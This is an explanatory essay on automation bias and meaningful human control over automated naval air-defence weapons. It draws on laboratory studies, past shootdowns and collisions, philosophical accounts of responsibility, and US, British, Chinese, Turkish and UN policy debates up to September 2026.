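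Explanations do not reliably help people judge a machine's recommendation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Teams did no better with explanations than with only the AI's answer and confidence. The study that Schneier on Security quotes found that explanations reduced aversion to AI advice and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. The two findings are compatible if explanations mainly make people more willing to accept advice. That would help a crew that rejects too many recommendations and harm one that approves too many.

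One possible safeguard is to ask for the person's own judgement first. Holbrook and colleagues did this, and most people still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Asking first does at least show how often the advice changes people's minds. Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further, by requiring a period of thought before the advice appears or showing it only on request. They cite evidence that such measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task, where nobody had to decide within seconds.

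In Skitka's experiment with pairs, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify. Students whose training explained automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many of the events that the machine failed to announce.

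*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people judged whether samples contained more dark or light cells. For one kind of sample, the AI's advice was wrong. People who had been warned about AI errors misjudged 32 per cent of those samples, compared with 35 per cent for people who had not been warned and 4 per cent for people who had no AI advice. In the next phase, the error rates were 15 per cent with the warning and 24 per cent without. The warning hardly stopped people from following the wrong advice at the time, but it may have limited how far they absorbed the AI's mistake.

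Training with planted errors lets operators experience the machine being wrong. This is promising because laboratory work on supervising automated systems suggests that people change their behaviour more after a failure than after a run of good performance. But if one recommendation in five is wrong in the simulator and only one in 50 is wrong at sea, trainees may learn to reject far too many correct recommendations. Instructors would see this only if they scored wrongful rejections as well as errors caught, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends for tests of AI use.

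Checking takes attention, so reducing operators' workload should also help, but an automated aid doesn't necessarily reduce workload. Skitka's students found the task equally difficult with and without the aid, and steered no better with it. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people on detecting undersea threats. Automatic cues did not improve their performance when they were alert. When they were tired, detection with the cues held up, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A sailor near the end of a night watch may therefore be least likely to reconsider a mistake.

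### The Navy's research after 1988

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy set up a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Over several years and many experiments, its researchers worked on training and on a new decision aid for combat information centres. At the time, psychologists were moving away from the theory that a good decision-maker lists the options and compares them. Studies of firefighters, commanders and others at work suggested that experts usually recognise a familiar kind of situation and take the first action that seems likely to work.

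Judging a situation by its resemblance to familiar ones is fast, but it goes wrong when the resemblance is misleading, as when an airliner leaving a military airfield looks like an attacking fighter. The researchers designed displays that showed how a track had moved over time and listed the evidence for and against it being a threat. An officer could see that an aircraft had been climbing without having to remember earlier altitude readings. The programme also trained teams to pass on important information before anyone asked for it and to correct each other's errors.

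A display of evidence leaves more of the judgement to the officer than a recommendation does. Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder that supports this approach. Accurate advice helped pilots deal with ice on their aircraft, but with wrong advice they did worse than with none. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the aircraft and let the pilot choose what to do. An evidence display still depends on good data. It would have helped with the airliner's altitude on Vincennes, but on Gettysburg it could have listed a friendly jet's missing IFF reply as evidence that the jet was not friendly.

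### From the laboratory to a trained watch team

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public with less than two hours of practice. A watch team has months of training, knows the local traffic, and can ask another ship or check another sensor. The cadets and the experienced radiologists both did better than less trained people, so we should not assume that a naval crew would follow two-thirds of bad advice. But CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

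Laboratory results may overstate how well a crew would catch a machine's mistakes. Experimenters need plenty of errors to measure, so they make the advice wrong far more often than a navy would accept. It was wrong in 6 per cent of the instructions in Skitka's experiment, 30 per cent of the later suggestions to the radiologists, and half the time in Holbrook's experiment. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew whose system has been right for a whole deployment may therefore be less prepared for a mistake than a student who has seen several in an hour.

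Stress and rank are also hard to reproduce. A student who disagrees with a robot risks nothing, whereas a junior sailor who questions a track may have to contradict a senior officer in front of the whole watch. But sailors also know that their own lives and other people's depend on the answer, which may make them check more carefully.

A navy could measure how often its crews catch errors by planting wrong recommendations in simulator exercises. It would need about 90 planted errors per display to distinguish reliably between a display with which crews catch 70 per cent of errors and one with which they catch 50 per cent. If it waited for errors to occur naturally, and they occurred in 2 per cent of recommendations, it would need about 4,500 recommendations per display.

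## What would make the final press meaningful

Experiments can measure how many of a machine's mistakes a crew catches, but not how good that check must be before the person at the control has really decided anything. This standard is usually called "meaningful human control", and writers on it often begin with the same example of inadequate control. Article 36 (2014), a British group that campaigns on weapons policy, described a person who "simply pressed a 'fire button' every time a light came on" and knew nothing else. The weapon cannot fire without that person, but a wire from the light to the weapon could replace them.

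The phrase "in the loop" accurately describes the person who makes the final press, but it gives only their position and sets no minimum for what they must know or be able to do. For this reason, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the US military should stop using it. DiNapoli quotes a former operator of C-RAM, a land-based gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, as saying that the human operator "just presses the button that gives the authorization".

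### Three operators

Three invented people on one warship show where the accounts of meaningful control differ. In each case the ship destroys an aircraft.

Adams is a tactical action officer with a minute to decide whether to fire. The display shows how the track has moved, which sensor supplied each piece of evidence and how often labels of this kind have been wrong. Adams reads it, checks with another ship and orders the shot.

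Brook is working at a console when a prompt appears with a track number and the word "engage". It will vanish in four seconds. Brook was watching a different part of the picture and does not know why the system chose this track, but presses anyway.

Yesterday Clarke, the captain, wrote and activated a doctrine statement like the earlier example, covering low, fast objects from the east that do not answer IFF as friends. Today the system fires under that rule without Clarke pressing anything.

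### An informed act

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), which set three requirements for each attack. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's purpose, the weapon's effects and why this object was suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

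Adams meets all three requirements. Brook took a positive action, and the navy could make Brook answer for it, but Brook had no information to assess. Clarke is harder to judge. Clarke knew what kind of object the rule covered and why the ship was there, but did nothing when this aircraft appeared. Article 36 wrote that setting some parameters of a weapon's mission is clearly not enough. But Clarke did take a positive action if activating the rule started the attack, so the verdict depends on how much one "attack" can include.

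Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) asked how far programming can count as human control and left the question open. Article 36 (2016) came closer to an answer, arguing that an attack may involve several shots at several objects but needs limits on its area and duration, because a commander can predict less as either grows. The group accepted that a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a smaller area of land.

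The risk to friendly aircraft grows with the time Clarke leaves the rule on. Suppose a friendly jet with a broken transponder flies through the area covered by the rule once every 50 hours on average. If the rule is on for ten minutes, the chance that such a jet flies through in that time is about 0.3 per cent. Over 24 hours, the chance is about 38 per cent. The rule could reasonably count as one attack that Clarke had considered if it was on for ten minutes with a raid on its way, but not if it was on for a whole day.

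Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from how armed forces already use weapons and rejected any definition that would forbid weapons in uncontroversial use. Their definition has three components. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. The second is that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that they act lawfully. The third is that engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the navy has trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

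On this account, Brook's four seconds are not the main problem. A fighter pilot may also have only seconds to fire at an aircraft visible only on instruments, and Horowitz and Scharre consider the pilot to be in control because the pilot already understands the situation and the missile. Brook would also be in control after watching the track for ten minutes before the prompt appeared. Brook's press would also be acceptable if an officer who understood the full situation had ordered it, though the officer would then have most of the control. Horowitz and Scharre allow people to rely on each other's decisions, with each person answering for their own part.

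Clarke does well under their definition, which allows defensive systems to fire without a press for each target because people set the rules, decide when to switch the system on, and watch it so they can switch it off. Clarke has done the first two, so someone on watch has to do the third.

A weakness of starting from accepted practice is that the practice may be poor. Patriot was in accepted use in 2003, and Horowitz and Scharre themselves cite its shootdowns of friendly aircraft as a real case in which responsibility could be missing. Their requirement for training and testing rules out Patriot as the Army used it then.

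The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, asked for much more in 2014. It wanted a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Even Adams might fail this standard, because nobody has full awareness of the sky around a warship. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that a thrown rock could never be called back. This is a good argument against requiring "full" awareness. It is weaker against requiring time to deliberate, which a ship often has, or a way to suspend the attack, which could simply mean holding back the next missile.

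### What the operator would have done otherwise

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft, put less weight on the moment of firing. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starts from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help, know that this is a good reason to go out, and still be unable to leave the house, because the process that keeps them indoors does not respond to that reason.

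Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines, so that a ship's sensors, software and crew form a single decision-making system. People have meaningful control over this system only if it meets two conditions.

The first condition is tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts behind those reasons. The philosophers borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which depends on what would have happened had the facts been different. For a warship, the test looks like this:

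- If the aircraft had been an attacker, the ship would have fired.
- If it had been an airliner, the ship would have held fire.

A run of correct results does not prove that a system passes. The philosophers describe a program that seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly, but was detecting snow in the background. The standing order that made USS Vincennes label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy" had a similar flaw. It based the label on where an aircraft came from, so an F-14 and an Airbus would have received the same one.

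The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Adams's approval is less clearly meaningful under the tracking condition, which requires that contrary evidence would have changed the order. If Adams would have approved the shot whatever the display showed, then having the information and a minute to decide made no difference. The airline pilots also had better evidence available when they shut down a healthy engine.

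Brook would have pressed for an airliner too, so Brook's press doesn't track whether the target is an attacker. But the test applies to the whole system. If the software behind the prompt reliably separates attackers from airliners, and some officer understands it and answers for it, the ship could be under meaningful human control even though Brook contributes nothing. Anyone who wants the last person's decision to matter will find this hard to accept, but it is useful for a navy to know that removing Brook would not reduce that control.

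Clarke can pass without pressing anything, as long as the rule spares the right objects and Clarke understands its gaps. The rule would fail for the friendly jet with the broken transponder. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system responds correctly every time and that someone must set a reasonable threshold for each use.

Their account also separates control from good conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot spare civilians and still uses it for an unlawful attack has control of the weapon and is plainly guilty.

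| Standard | Adams | Brook | Clarke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, positive action and accountability for each attack | Passes | Fails for lack of information | Passes only if activating the rule began this attack |
| Informed and lawful decision, with a tested weapon and trained crew | Passes | Fails, unless someone with the information gave the order | Passes if someone on watch can switch the system off |
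| Full awareness, time to deliberate and a means of stopping | Doubtful | Fails | Fails |
| Tracking and tracing | Passes if contrary evidence would have changed the order | The press adds nothing, but the ship may still pass | Passes if the rule spares the right objects and Clarke knows its limits |

Nobody argues that Brook's press amounts to control by itself. The disagreement is over Clarke, and whether a decision made the day before can govern the shot.

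### Nobody to blame, or the nearest person

Suppose the aircraft that Clarke's rule destroyed was friendly. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, there may be nobody we can fairly blame, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. The programmers could not foresee this choice, and may have warned that the weapon would sometimes go wrong. The commander ordered its use but did not pick the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer.

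Sparrow's argument depends on a weapon whose choices nobody could predict. An officer who read Clarke's doctrine statement and thought about returning jets could have seen the danger, so the argument doesn't fit that case. It fits a learned classifier better, since even the classifier's engineers may not know which objects it will mislabel.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a more ordinary gap, which can arise even when the machine is not opaque. The programmers know the system's limits but assume commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept responsibility but think the system is better than it is. Everyone acts in good faith, but no one both understands the limits and accepts responsibility. Something similar happened with Patriot, whose testers knew about the misclassifications when its crews did not.

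Institutions usually fill such a gap with what Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, named a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled, which protects the system and its makers. Brook would be easy to blame, because Brook's name is on the watch list and the press was recorded.

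DiNapoli applies the idea to the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. After investigating, the Navy blamed the crew for complacency, overconfidence and poor knowledge of their equipment. It charged the captain with homicide, and a chief petty officer responsible for training on the navigation system with dereliction of duty.

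The National Transportation Safety Board also examined the ship's touch-screen steering system, which in backup manual mode let another station take over the steering without the helm's agreement. Control passed to a second console by accident, the crew became confused about who was steering, and the ship turned into the tanker's path. The board found that the design made the operators' errors more likely. According to reporting that DiNapoli quotes, nobody responsible for developing or installing the system faced any known consequences.

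The crew did make mistakes, but someone can be at fault and still carry other people's share of the blame. Inquiries do not always blame the nearest person. The court of inquiry on USS Saratoga, for example, did not blame the operator who pushed the button. Elish's idea better fits the reprimand recommended for Patriot's tactical director, who had not realised that his order would launch a missile.

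In *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Khyati Singh calls this arrangement "accountability by default". The last operator bears all the responsibility, although nobody can exercise real choice without the time and information to contest the machine's output.

The usual reply to Sparrow is that we can hold commanders and designers responsible for their own choices. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reason similarly about pilots, who have a duty to check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Designers have a duty to make that check possible.

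Clarke could answer for activating a rule without asking which friendly jets were due back. The designers could answer for a prompt that allowed Brook four seconds to respond without giving a reason, and the officers who accepted the prompt for putting it on a warship. None of them chose to destroy this aircraft, but each took a risk with somebody else's life. Sometimes the risk will have been justified. If Clarke faced a real raid, limited the rule to ten minutes and checked on returning flights, and a jet appeared that nobody could have known about, the death may be a tragedy for which no one deserves blame. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, someone ought to have known and nobody did.

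The reply works only if the people upstream can know enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, listed what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous weapon. His list includes how the weapon's accuracy and explosive power compare with those of human-operated weapons, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular place, how closely people must supervise it, whether the staff can switch it off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently judge all of this. An order that makes the commander responsible does not help if the commander has never seen the test results.

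Designers are hard to blame for a different reason. Hundreds of people may have worked on a combat system, each doing a small part of the job reasonably well. The USS John S. McCain case also shows that a bad design can be identified without anyone facing consequences for it. The reply establishes that blame could reach the right people, but only if institutions are willing to assign it.

### A decision for each attack, or control from the start

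Peter Asaro, a philosopher and co-founder of ICRAC, holds that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. In DiNapoli's summary of the position, that person must be trained, well informed and accountable, and must have enough time to deliberate.

Article 36 explains why people should make a fresh judgement for each attack. They have to judge a target in its circumstances at the time, and their information goes out of date. If a machine could move from one attack to the next on a single approval, armed forces could gradually stretch the meaning of "an attack" until one approval covered a whole operation. That operation might look acceptable overall but include many shots that nobody would have approved individually.

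Those who favour earlier control point out that the last person has little left to decide. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied military targeting, argues that targeting decisions are spread over many people and stages, so looking for control in the final act will miss most of it. Horowitz and Scharre describe bombing missions against fixed targets, in which lawyers, staff and commanders may choose the target, while sensors and computers find it and guide the bomb. The pilot may have had no part in choosing the target, but hardly anyone would say that such a strike lacks human control.

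Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024), in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, use an invented military base to separate the stages. Attackers keep driving cars full of explosives at its gate. The organisation acquires rapid-fire guns, the base commander authorises their installation and sets the zone they may fire into, and a guard at the gate orders them to fire. Because space is tight, the zone cannot be kept entirely clear of the base's own staff. By the time a car accelerates, the guard can decide whether to fire but cannot change the zone's shape, which may determine who dies.

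Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* gives operators the tasks of guiding the system, observing it and terminating an engagement. It finds that in some ways they have the least control of anyone involved. Designers have already chosen the training data and the display, and commanders have chosen the area, the permitted targets and the time limits.

NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, a research report released in January 2026, distinguishes real-time from prior control, control by one person from control by several, and direct from indirect control. Adams's order is direct and given in real time, while Clarke's is indirect and given beforehand. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the NATO group concluded that control is a property of the whole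 arrangement of people, machines and organisations and needs attention throughout a system's life. The NATO report offers 17 methods for achieving it, including technical design practices, measures of situational awareness and training. A list this broad helps engineers, but it also makes it easier for a navy to adopt the convenient methods and leave the last operator as badly placed as Brook.

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, proposed earlier control in two publications in 2026. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), they argue that as systems become more autonomous, human judgement shifts from the moment of action to design and policy. Software may narrow the options before any person looks at them. They see less danger in autonomy itself than in people who only watch and in responsibility shared so widely that nobody feels it.

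As a remedy, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, propose a model called Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. It would build the commander's intent, the limits of the operation and the means of governing the system into the software, so that they apply continuously. They contrast this with "episodic human intervention", such as a single press. On Clarke's ship, the software might hold instructions to protect the carrier, stay clear of the civil airway and treat any object on a return route as a possible friend, and would apply them to every track all day.

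A doctrine statement is already a simple form of this, and it has the same weakness, because software can apply only the intent that somebody managed to express. "Protect the carrier" and "spare returning jets" will sometimes conflict, and someone has to decide beforehand which takes priority.

*Losing the Loop* does keep a role for people. Annett and Giordano propose compulsory human checkpoints when an operation crosses set thresholds of escalation, outputs that operators can understand, and logs that auditors can inspect. Their model would adjust autonomy to the mission, with deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. At sea, high risk and short time often occur together, as when a fast missile track appears close to a civil airway. Annett and Giordano do not specify, in the model as described, whether such a case calls for more human involvement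 or more autonomy.

The best objection to requiring a decision for each attack is that the operator may not have time to make one. If eight missiles arrive together and leave 1.4 seconds for each, a compulsory press delays firing and exposes the operator to blame for approving something they had little time to consider. It may also encourage designers to take less care with the software because they expect a person to catch its mistakes.

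The best objection to earlier control is that nobody writing a rule can foresee all the facts it will be applied to. Clarke could not have known that one jet would lose its transponder this morning. Plans also change, as they did for the returning jets on the night USS Gettysburg fired at two of them. And when control is spread over designers, lawyers and commanders, each can assume that another was in charge.

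Which kind of control prevents more wrongful shots depends largely on whether the operator really checks. Suppose better rules and testing would have prevented 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations in the earlier example. The operator who checked 30 per cent of all recommendations stopped fewer than half that many, while an operator who checked everything stopped 14. Late approval is therefore a weak control when Brook is the operator, but may well not be when Adams is.

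A late decision is most useful when something important has changed since the rule was written and the operator can see the change. One way to combine a late decision with a rule written in advance is to make Clarke's rule expire every half hour unless somebody renews it. At the rate used above, the chance that a friendly jet meets the rule in any half hour is about 1 per cent. If the officer renews the rule out of habit each time, the chance over 24 hours is still 38 per cent. Renewal helps only if the officer first finds out which aircraft are due back and changes the rule to account for them.

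### Questions for a real ship

Small Wars Journal offers three tests for a person who approves targets that AI recommends. The person must be able to explain the recommendation, have enough time to assess it, and remain free to reject it even when the machine's confidence is high. These tests can be turned into checks for an inspector to make on board.

**Can the operator give the reason?** The operator should know what data the system used, what pattern led to the recommendation and what errors the system is known to make, but does not need to understand the code. Brook could say only that there was a prompt. An instructor could test this knowledge in a simulator by pausing the exercise just before the press, blanking the screens and asking what the identification is based on.

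A fluent answer is not quite enough, because people can give good reasons for decisions that did not depend on those reasons. The instructor could therefore run the same engagement twice, changing one fact that ought to matter, such as whether the aircraft is climbing or diving. A crew who fire both times may have good reason to, perhaps because the other evidence was overwhelming. But if they fire both times in most such pairs, their approval doesn't depend much on the facts that ought to matter.

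**Can the operator refuse without penalty?** The regulations will probably allow this, but it is more informative to ask when somebody last refused and what happened to them afterwards. The protection has to cover refusals that turn out to be wrong, provided the operator had an honest reason, because otherwise a sailor who refuses in front of a senior officer risks being punished for a mistake.

Approval records can help show whether an operator is catching errors, but only if the navy knows roughly how often the system errs. Suppose an operator has approved 500 recommendations in a row. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, an operator who catches 70 per cent of the errors would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving all 500, so the record would be strong evidence that the operator is not catching them. If only 0.1 per cent are wrong, the same operator would have about a 70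 per cent chance of approving all 500, and the record would be very weak evidence.

The display should show the operator the chance that this particular contact is labelled correctly, the age and origin of the evidence, and any fault in the equipment. An inspector could recreate Gettysburg's problem by disabling the simulated IFF without warning, then time how long the crew take to notice.

The same information needs to be kept after the engagement. The Vincennes tapes did not cover the captain's console. The logs that Annett and Giordano recommend would be much more useful if they recorded what was on each screen at the moment of the press. Investigators could then tell whether an operator ignored a warning or never received it, which would also make it harder to blame Brook for the system's failures.

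**Can the operator stop the weapon?** This can be tested by timing the stop. Suppose a sailor needs three seconds to realise that something is wrong and four to tell the right person, who needs two more to act. The stop takes nine seconds, which is too slow if the prompt lasts only four. The length of the chain of communication matters as much as anyone's alertness. Saratoga's tactical action officer had enough time to prevent the launch but had no line to the launcher.

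For Clarke's rule, the question applies to the officer on watch while the captain is elsewhere. That officer needs to know that the rule is active, what it covers and how to switch it off, and must be allowed to switch it off without first finding Clarke.

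## What law and policy require

It may be hard to name a rule that a ship has broken, even if its operators cannot explain, refuse or stop a shot. No treaty requires a person to press a button before a weapon fires. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits what people may attack and requires them to check their targets, but it does not prescribe a firing control. National policies address human involvement more directly, but most are worded loosely enough to cover both manual and automatic firing.

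### Duties of the person who authorises fire

The main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain, China, France and Russia are parties. The United States and Turkey are not, although the United States accepts the basic duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The protocol's detailed rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land. For fighting at sea or in the air, it requires "all reasonable precautions" and otherwise leaves the older law of naval warfare in place. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of that law by a group of lawyers and naval experts, sets out much the same duties for ships.

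Distinction means attacking only military objectives, such as enemy warships or attack aircraft, and not an airliner carrying passengers. If in doubt, the crew should presume that an airliner is civilian. The law does not quantify doubt, but in the earlier example, an officer who knew that a "hostile" label had only a 9 per cent chance of being right could not reasonably fire on the label alone. A fire-control radar locked on to the ship raised the chance that the label was right to 98 per cent, which most officers would probably accept.

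Proportionality applies once the target is a lawful one. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. At sea, the question arises when a gunboat shelters beside a ferry, or when the wreckage of a drone would fall on a crowded harbour. It did not arise for the captain of USS Vincennes because he did not know that the aircraft he fired on was carrying passengers.

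Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* summarises the duty to take precautions as a requirement that those who plan or decide on an attack do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. An officer who has three minutes must therefore do more to verify the target than one who has five seconds.

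They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. This means ordering the crew to hold fire before launch, and can mean destroying the missile in flight after launch if the crew have the means. The weakness of this wording is that an operator who never checks the target may not notice a reason to stop. The duty to verify partly makes up for this by requiring people to check before they fire.

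None of these duties protects a navy's own aircraft. In law, an attack is an act of violence against an adversary, so firing on the American F/A-18s and the British Tornado was a matter for rules of engagement, safety rules and military discipline. The law of armed conflict would have permitted a far more careless system than either service wanted, as long as it harmed only friendly forces.

Iran sued the United States over the Vincennes shootdown at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The judges therefore never decided whether the crew had taken the precautions the law required. A criminal case against the captain would have been harder still, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and he believed he was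 shooting at a fighter.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis of the US position by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The level may differ between weapons, missions and even functions of the same weapon.

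This rule governs the weapon's design, and a weapon can allow an operator to exercise judgement even if the operator never does. Other provisions require anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, which must also give them feedback on the system's status. The feedback requirement should prevent situations like the one on USS Gettysburg, where the sailors did not know that their IFF system had failed.

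The directive's definitions determine how much scrutiny a weapon receives before it enters service. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, but it may find, track, identify and prioritise them and time the shot. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop before they do unacceptable damage. Aegis is semi-autonomous in its Auto SM setting, which waits for a person to authorise firing, and operator-supervised in Auto-Special, which fires without waiting for authorisation.

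Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and before the military fields it. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from this approval if they defend a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle themselves, provided they target objects, not people. Auto-Special and the automatic mode of Phalanx fit this exemption well. An aircraft presumably counts as an object even with a pilot inside, so the restriction to objects would not prevent a mistake like the one that destroyed the Tornado. The 2023 version added a similar exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, where the supervisor may be many miles away.

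On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A system could do that and still fire without requesting approval, if a commander had authorised it to. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the department that month to ask how it would stop foreign adversaries from manipulating such weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm.

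The deadline passed, and as of late September the government had not published a new version, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua that retells a Washington Post investigation. The 2023 text therefore shows what US policy has been, but it may not last.

### Britain, China and Turkey

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy statement published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise the weapon as it operates, or control it beforehand by setting its operating limits. The ministry gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where live supervision could be a hindrance because the ship's defences might have to fire faster than a person could react. British policy would therefore accept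 a doctrine statement as a form of human control, at least for fast missiles.

China's position appears stricter but covers very few weapons. In papers submitted to the United Nations in 2018 and 2022, China classed autonomous weapons as unacceptable only if they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to do things that people did not expect. Almost no navy would want such a weapon, since a gun that nobody can switch off endangers the ship that carries it. China accepts highly autonomous weapons if people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the law. The automatic modes in service on warships today would meet these conditions.

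At talks in Geneva in September 2026, the delegate of Turkey, which has a large navy and builds its own drones, said that references to human control should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also wanted it on record that a weapon could act alone within limits that a person had already authorised, including for self-protection. The wording comes from an unofficial transcript that the United Nations produced by speech recognition.

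All three governments therefore allow a ship to defend itself automatically, but they differ in what they require beforehand. Britain calls for human involvement suited to the situation, so a critic could argue that a captain who leaves an automatic-fire rule on all day has not met that standard. Under China's definition, the captain would need only a lawful target and a working way to switch the system off.

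### Geneva: what counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have discussed common rules on lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted possible elements of an agreement.

In December 2025 the working draft of the GGE on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft report that the chair circulated in July 2026 set out specific measures. In comments on a revision, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked negotiators to keep two of them. One would ensure that only a person could change the weapon's targets or mission limits, and the other would let people switch the weapon off. Both would suit a warship, where the captain's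 doctrine statement would set the targets and limits and the key that disables firing would serve as the off switch. Neither measure would require anyone to approve individual shots.

The definition determines which weapons the measures cover. On the final day, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the working definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. Under that reading, Aegis would be an autonomous weapon because it has an automatic setting, even on a ship whose captain never uses that setting.

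The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if the software decides which objects within a broad category to attack. An officer who looks at four incoming tracks and orders the ship to engage those four has chosen a specific group. A doctrine statement that covers any low, fast object from the east describes a category, and the system picks out the objects in it. This distinction is sensible because the officer has at least seen the four tracks, but it does not depend on how well the officer has checked them.

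### Geneva: the September deletions

In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) linked the July draft's requirements for predictable and reliable weapons to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Delegates gave their first reactions to a revised version on 3 September. According to another unofficial transcript from the United Nations (2026), Switzerland considered it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against weakening it further, while France could accept it. The chair had already removed a paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph dealt with matters such as manufacturing.

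By Friday, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) was reporting that the two countries' objections might prevent any agreement, but the experts adopted a report by consensus that evening. According to Tan's retelling of a later Washington Post account, the negotiators met behind closed doors, with the cameras off and no civil society observers in the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

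IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the two countries secured the removal of several clauses, including requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably and that humans review targets selected by AI. The review requirement was the deleted clause most relevant to the decision to authorise fire with a firing key. The newspaper relied on three people with knowledge of the talks and on documents it had seen, so its account is well supported, though the two governments may describe their motives differently. It also noted that Directive 3000.09 has provisions similar to some of the deleted ones. The United States was thus resisting international commitments to safeguards that it had already adopted as policy and was about to revise.

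The Dutch foreign minister called the agreement among 128 states an important step, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Geneva: the November conference

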